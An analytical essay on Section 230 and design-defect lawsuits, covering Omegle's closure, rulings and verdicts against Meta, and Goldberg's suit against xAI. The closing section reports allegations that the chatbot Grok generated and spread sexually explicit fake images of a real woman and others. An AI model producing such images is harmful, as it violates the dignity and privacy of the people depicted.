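Omegle is the closest test of the prediction that lawsuits will close small services. Leif K-Brooks launched it when he was 18 and later stated in a court filing that he was its only employee. Jurecic and Pompilio, citing BBC News, report that it had about 34 million monthly visits in January 2020, 65 million in January 2021, and 70.6 million in January 2023. The BBC also found that Omegle had been mentioned in more than 50 cases against pedophiles in recent years.

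K-Brooks said that software and "a wonderful team of human moderators" monitored the site, and that evidence Omegle collected had helped put offenders in prison. He was the only employee, but the moderators could have been contractors, whom many services use. For some time, though, the homepage carried a warning that human behavior was "fundamentally uncontrollable" and that visitors used Omegle at their own peril, which suggests limited confidence in the moderation.

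A.M. and Omegle settled on November 2, 2023, and K-Brooks took the site down on November 8. In 404 Media's *Omegle, the Site That Paired Strangers for Video Chats, Is Dead*, Goldberg attributed the closure to the mediation that produced the settlement, and Jurecic and Pompilio report that she said the closure was a condition of the deal. In his farewell note, K-Brooks blamed unspecified "attacks" and said running the site was no longer sustainable, "financially nor psychologically." A week later he added a line thanking A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle," with a link to a filing in her case.

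The case had lasted two years without reaching trial. By Engine's estimates, Omegle's two failed attempts to get it dismissed would have cost between $30,000 and $160,000. Omegle also faced other suits. Another plaintiff, who said the site had paired her with an abuser in 2020 when she was 11, had sued on September 28, also for $22 million. Omegle's response was due two days after K-Brooks closed the site. The parents in *M.H. v. Omegle* were appealing their loss.

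A.M. sued Omegle under FOSTA as well as for defective design. In July 2022, Judge Michael Mosman dismissed the FOSTA claims but let her rewrite one of them, and she then alleged that Omegle knowingly introduced children to predators. While he was considering the new version, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case against Reddit that for such a claim to succeed, a website must have taken part in the trafficking itself, not just knowingly ignored it.

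Mosman let A.M.'s claim proceed even under that stricter test, because she alleged that Omegle's whole business depended on the abuse. Sex trafficking normally involves someone paying for sex. Fordyce had paid Omegle nothing, but Mosman accepted Omegle's advertising revenue as the commercial element. Jurecic and Pompilio consider this a rather broad definition of trafficking.

When it settled, Omegle faced a trafficking claim under FOSTA as well as the design and failure-to-warn claims. Goldberg's firm credits both product liability and trafficking law for the result. The closure isn't evidence of what a design claim would do on its own, and the trafficking claim may have frightened K-Brooks more, since it accused him of running a trafficking venture.

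Masnick saw the closure as a loss. Techdirt's *Omegle Shuts Down After Facing Ruinous Lawsuits* argues that such suits "destroy the good actors" and leave abusers to carry on elsewhere, often on sites that are less willing to help the police. Masnick also mentioned innocent uses, including a friend who practiced card tricks on strangers. His claim that Omegle was a good actor rests largely on K-Brooks's farewell note, and he offered no evidence that the abuse had moved. Some of it probably did. But Omegle was unusually easy for children to find and use, and another site would fully replace it only if it were equally easy.

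Goldberg wanted Omegle to close, and her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, called its end "our client's greatest hope all along." K-Brooks had complained that he could satisfy his critics only by no longer offering the service, and that seems to have been true of A.M. Part of EFF's prediction came true, because a small service closed before any jury had heard the evidence. EFF assumed that such a closure would leave the public worse off, which is doubtful in Omegle's case.

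Jurecic and Pompilio take a position between the two. They found it hard to argue that Omegle was a net force for good, and they expected its closure to do less damage than the closures that followed FOSTA. The trafficking rulings, which protected Reddit but not Omegle, also fairly reassured them. But they worried that lawyers could use the same legal tools against less harmful sites, or that cautious companies would over-moderate to avoid Omegle's fate.

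### Criminal conduct and small companies

Goldberg's main answer to the free-speech objection is that her cases have nothing to do with free speech. "This is about criminal conduct," she told Mother Jones in 2022. In her 2024 testimony, she asked Congress to distinguish between hosting defamation and enabling crime, and said that Section 230 should protect the first but not the second.

That is a good description of what Fordyce did to A.M., but it doesn't answer EFF or Goldman. They were worried about everyone else who would have to show identification, give up a VPN or lose a place to talk because of the remedy, and were not defending Fordyce's speech.

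Goldberg's proposals also apply to much more than criminal content. According to Broadband Breakfast's *House Witnesses Mixed on Proposed Section 230 Repeal*, she wanted Congress to repeal the statute without replacing it. As a fallback, she proposed in writing that services lose immunity for claims over any content they recommend by algorithm. Such content makes up much of what people see on social media, and nearly all of it is lawful.

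Goldberg is more persuasive about company size. In Miller's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, the subcommittee's chair asks whether reform should exempt small technology companies. Goldberg said no, and cited Omegle, "run by one person," and a two-person website that tells people how to kill themselves. She said Omegle had 60 million "unique visitors" a month. The BBC's figures were for visits, and one person can make many, but the site was enormous by either measure. Her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, had made the same point in 2022, after the ruling on A.M.'s design claims.

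Tummarello also opposed a size limit. She told the chair that a company can have "a lot of users with a very small team," as Omegle did. She saw this as a reason to protect companies of every size, while Goldberg thought it was a reason not to protect any of them.

Headcount is a bad measure of danger, as Omegle showed, but a harmless forum with one employee may still be unable to afford a legal defense. Goldberg answered that other small businesses manage without immunity, and she cited federal figures showing that about half of them last five years. She also argued that critics exaggerate the threat to Wikipedia, their favorite example. The foundation behind it had $274 million in assets in 2023 and has won cases in France and Romania, where Section 230 doesn't apply. But an organization that rich is a poor guide to how a hobbyist's message board would fare. Her solution for hobbyists is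 to behave responsibly and buy liability insurance, but her testimony did not estimate what a policy would cost.

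## How far design claims now get before Section 230 stops them

The cost of insuring a small site depends partly on how early a court can end a weak case. Under Section 230, a court can grant a motion to dismiss before either side has handed over any documents. But trial judges sometimes deny these motions when they should grant them. Whether the company can then appeal immediately depends on what kind of protection the statute gives.

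Immunity from suit is a right to stay out of the case altogether. Government officials have a form of it, called qualified immunity, for conduct that violated no established right. A trial would destroy this immunity, so an official who loses a motion to dismiss on this ground can appeal immediately. A defense to liability is only a reason the defendant should win. An appeals court can still enforce it after the trial by throwing out the verdict, so the defendant normally has to wait until then to appeal.

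For a company, the difference between appealing immediately and waiting until after trial is mostly money. If it waits and wins, it owes no damages, but it usually can't recover what it spent on discovery and trial. Immediate appeals are expensive too, and plaintiffs bear part of the cost. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed one in 2024 that wasn't resolved until August 2026, and the judges never decided the main question.

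### California v. Meta

That appeal ended in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It came out of thousands of lawsuits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general, who say social media companies designed their apps to addict children and failed to verify ages. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling the cases together in a federal trial court in California, went through the apps feature by feature. She ruled that Section 230 blocked claims over features that involved Meta's role as a publisher, which she called "a fairly significant limitation," and let other claims go ahead.

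Goldberg has a small part in this litigation. In the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 1*, Gonzalez Rogers put her on the plaintiffs' steering committee, among the lawyers with "supportive roles." Her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, dates the appointment to November 2022. Other lawyers argued the appeal.

Meta first asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, and she refused. After a later ruling, it appealed without asking her, and TikTok joined. Meta relied on a narrow exception for rulings that a court can't effectively review once a case is over, so it had to show that Section 230 gives immunity from suit.

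On August 10, 2026, the three judges unanimously held that Section 230 does not protect companies from being sued, as opposed to being held liable. Meta's best textual argument relied on the sentence "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed," which applies to state laws that conflict with Section 230. Meta argued that if the second half protects companies from liability, the first half must protect them from being sued. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that "cause of action" might cover suits that seek a court order instead of damages, while "liability" might cover orders by state agencies. Congress might also have repeated itself to be safe.

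Her stronger point was that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to prevent a trial. One antitrust statute, for example, gives defendants a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." Section 230 has nothing comparable. Meta's reading would also have the odd result that a company would be immune from suit over a state product liability claim but not over a federal trafficking claim, because the sentence Meta relied on covers only state and local law.

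The Ninth Circuit dismissed both the appeals and the plaintiffs' cross-appeals over the claims they had lost because it had no power to hear them yet. It did not decide whether Section 230 bars the addiction claims. Gonzalez Rogers can still change her mind. She had expressed "skepticism" about the failure-to-warn claims and let them continue only "for now."

The ruling gives Goldberg part of what she and Ekeland sought in 2019, when they asked the Supreme Court to classify Section 230 as a defense. They also wanted judges to stop using the statute on motions to dismiss, which judges can still do.

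### What the critics think an early appeal is worth

EFF called the result "absurd." In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) relied mainly on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by a larger Ninth Circuit panel. That panel wrote that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles," as well as from liability. A three-judge panel can't overrule a larger one, so if that sentence settled the matter, Nguyen had to follow it.

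Nguyen cited *Roommates.com* several times but never mentioned the sentence, which is a weakness in an opinion on that subject. Addressing it probably would not have changed the outcome, because *Roommates.com* did not decide when a company can appeal, and Nguyen explained that the court's earlier references to "immunity from suit" were not binding because none of those cases had considered the question. The sentence is good evidence of what the court once thought Section 230 was for.

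Masnick made the same complaint in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), quoting a warning from *Roommates.com* that websites will "face death by ten thousand duck-bites" if courts don't resolve close cases in favor of immunity. He considers early dismissal of bad cases the main benefit of Section 230. Like Tummarello, he expects sites to delete posts to avoid litigation.

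Companies still win motions to dismiss under Section 230, which gets them out of a case at the start. In March 2026 alone, Goldman (2026) reported in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* and neighboring posts that Google had won Section 230 rulings over suspended advertisements and over search results about a dismissed rape charge. Both critics therefore overstate what changed. EFF, for example, wrote that under the court's logic, anyone hosting other people's speech would have to endure discovery, summary judgment or trial before Section 230 could protect them.

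The Ninth Circuit had never before decided whether companies could appeal immediately, so it is also hard to say that it took away a right they had been using. In 2023 it dismissed an appeal of this kind, although the company in that case had not invoked the exception. The only other federal appeals court to decide the point, the Tenth Circuit, ruled against immediate appeals in 2016.

The critics' argument is stronger for design claims than for ordinary ones. Few judges will get a suit over a defamatory review wrong, but a suit over an age check or a recommendation system could go either way, as the conflicting rulings on Omegle and Grindr showed. A judge is therefore more likely to wrongly refuse to dismiss a design claim, and the company has no right to appeal that refusal before paying for discovery. It can ask for permission to appeal, but it must persuade the trial judge who just ruled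 against it.

EFF added that the Ninth Circuit no longer lets defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion appeal immediately either. The court overruled its own precedent on this in *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025). The ruling weakens Goldberg's answer to Congress that anti-SLAPP laws would protect companies if Section 230 were gone.

EPIC, which had filed a brief for the plaintiffs, welcomed the August ruling. Its *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) argued that a separate appeal at each stage would let defendants make cases longer and more expensive, and that companies try hard to avoid discovery because it exposes their internal documents. Discovery matters to plaintiffs like Herrick, who never got to find out how Grindr's location system worked.

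EPIC is thinking about Meta, which can easily afford lawyers, while EFF is thinking about someone who runs a message board, and each is right about its own example. The same rule on appeals applies to both, and nobody in this exchange offered figures on how often small services lose a Section 230 motion they should have won.

### An early appeal that Meta lost

The Massachusetts attorney general sued Meta, alleging that it designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively and misled the public about the app's safety. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, agreed to hear Meta's early appeal on the Section 230 question. On April 10, 2026, the court ruled unanimously against Meta.

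The features at issue included infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, disappearing posts, and notifications. The court held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it concerns the company's spreading of information and seeks to hold the company liable for harm from the content of that information. The claim over Instagram's features met the first condition but not the second, because the state blamed the features for keeping children on the app, whatever the posts were about. The deception claims rested on Meta's own statements, so they did not depend on users' content either.

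Meta replied, correctly, that the features could not addict anyone without content to look at. Goldman's thought experiment about an Omegle that matches people but never lets them talk is similar. The court answered that a feature can need content to work without the content being the cause of the harm. For example, an endless feed of cooking videos might keep a child awake as effectively as any other.

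Goldman thinks the distinction is false. A newspaper decides whether to run a story, whether to put it on the front page, and how large to make the headline, and he regards all of these as parts of one decision to publish. He also criticized the court for analyzing the word "publisher" at length while ignoring "speaker," which appears two words later in the statute. He argued that "Section 230 is dead" if a plaintiff can sue over how a service presents a post, because every plaintiff will do so.

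The newspaper comparison is persuasive about what publishing involves, and the court largely agreed with it. The court described Instagram's features as publishing tools, so it refused to treat the case like *Lemmon*, where the speed filter had nothing to do with publishing. Goldman approved of that part, but his prediction goes too far. Someone defamed by a post could complain that Instagram's design promoted it, but the injury would still come from what the post said, and the court's second element would still block the claim.

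The Massachusetts test would probably help Goldberg's clients less than it helped the state. Infinite scroll can harm users regardless of what any particular post says. Herrick's visitors, however, came because of what the fake profiles said, and Fordyce used messages to manipulate A.M. Both clients could still argue that the platform should have kept a dangerous person out, but they could not easily argue that the content made no difference.

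### Two verdicts and a settlement

Juries have now accepted similar arguments. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and caused her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it compensation, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for the rest. Her claims concerned features built to hold users' attention, and *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they included failure to warn.

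Shortly before that, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that Goldman said involved similar arguments. He warned that thousands of other plaintiffs were waiting and that total damages could reach "many tens of billions of dollars."

Goldberg brought neither case. Another firm represented K.G.M., according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The Los Angeles case used the same basic theory as Goldberg's suits, but it did not involve a stalker or predator who used the app to reach a victim.

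Meta and YouTube asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. Kuhl refused on June 9. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." She reached the same conclusion about YouTube.

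Kuhl's ruling is a limited test of Section 230 because a judge must defer to the jury on the facts after a verdict, and she had already rejected the same argument about the law several times. Both companies said they would appeal, and an appeals court will consider the legal question afresh. Goldman thinks the companies have several good grounds for appeal, including whether product liability covers an intangible service. He also noted that the jury was not unanimous and that K.G.M. had suffered a great deal of trauma unrelated to social media, which makes causation harder to prove.

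The federal cases were close to their own first trial when the Ninth Circuit ruled. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that Meta was due to face four states in Oakland, with opening arguments on August 18, and that the court denied Meta's emergency request for a delay. In August, states also reached a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion, though accounts differ on how many joined.

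A settlement on that scale shows how much financial pressure design claims can create, but it sets no precedent. It binds only the parties who sign it, and no judge has to decide whether Section 230 barred the claims. The same is true of A.M.'s smaller settlement with Omegle.

The August decision on appeals may make this more common, because many companies would rather settle than go through a trial before appealing to the Ninth Circuit. The defendants most likely to get a ruling from that court are those that can afford to lose at trial first.

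### Claims that Section 230 still blocks

Besides Grindr's win against Goldberg's client, companies have won other major design cases in this period. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her product liability claims. In April 2026, Goldman still cited the decision as an implicit retreat from that court's earlier, narrower reading of the statute.

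A New York appeals court reached a similar result in July 2025 in *Patterson v. Meta*, brought by survivors and relatives of people killed in the 2022 racist attack on a Buffalo supermarket. They argued that several platforms had addicted the gunman and fed him racist material. The court dismissed the claims by three votes to two, a split that lets the losing side appeal a legal question to the state's highest court.

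These rulings conflict with the addiction cases less than they seem to. The plaintiffs in *M.P.* and *Patterson* said that the platforms had recommended racist material to men who then acted on it. Even the Massachusetts test would probably bar such a claim, because the harm depends on what the posts said. But the *Patterson* plaintiffs also argued an addiction theory, so the courts do partly disagree.

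The Ninth Circuit ruled for the defense again in 2026, with obvious reluctance. Two Rohingya women had sued Meta, saying that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar. After losing, they asked the full court to reconsider its reading of Section 230. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that Meta opposed the request in June.

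Goldman was unhappy even though Meta had won. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, he objected that the lower court had not decided the case on Section 230, yet the appeals judges raised the statute themselves, asked for extra briefs on it, and then criticized how it applied. He called this "a blazing red flag of judicial activism." The judges' actions suggest that some on the court are looking for a chance to narrow the law.

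The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement. In August 2026, Meta asked it to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue addiction claims, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). The petition raises the question of whether Section 230 bars such claims at all, which the Ninth Circuit avoided. EPIC wrote that Meta had also taken the California case to the Court, although EPIC may have meant the Nevada petition. It added that the justices had refused every recent Section 230 petition.

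### When the company's own software makes the content

One of Goldberg's newest cases avoids much of this argument. On January 15, 2026, her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, on behalf of Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk. The firm says xAI's chatbot, Grok, created and spread sexually explicit fake images of St. Clair. Goldberg still uses the language of product liability, calling xAI "a not reasonably safe product" in a statement quoted by Newsday. But in the complaint, quoted in The Verge Today's *Ashley st clair elon musk grok undressing lawsuit*, the firm answers Section 230 more directly by arguing that what Grok generates "is xAI's own creation."

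If that is right, there is no third-party content and the statute doesn't apply. xAI could respond that a user supplied the photograph and typed the request. That defense seems weak, because a company loses protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the content, and the user did not draw the picture.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled similarly against the genealogy company Ancestry, which had put people's old yearbook photographs into emails advertising its service. The judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage because Ancestry had written the advertisements, even though others had taken the photographs. Goldman, who objects to most rulings against Section 230 defendants, reported this one without complaint. Masnick's Techdirt article *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes the Grok scandal as one about the chatbot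 "being willing to produce" the images.

So far, St. Clair and xAI have mostly fought over where to hold the case. The case moved to federal court in New York almost immediately, and xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, saying that its terms of service required her to sue there. In August, xAI was still asking the Texas court to let that suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In California, a separate group of women has brought a proposed class action over Grok's images, and on September 28 a federal judge there refused to pause it or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
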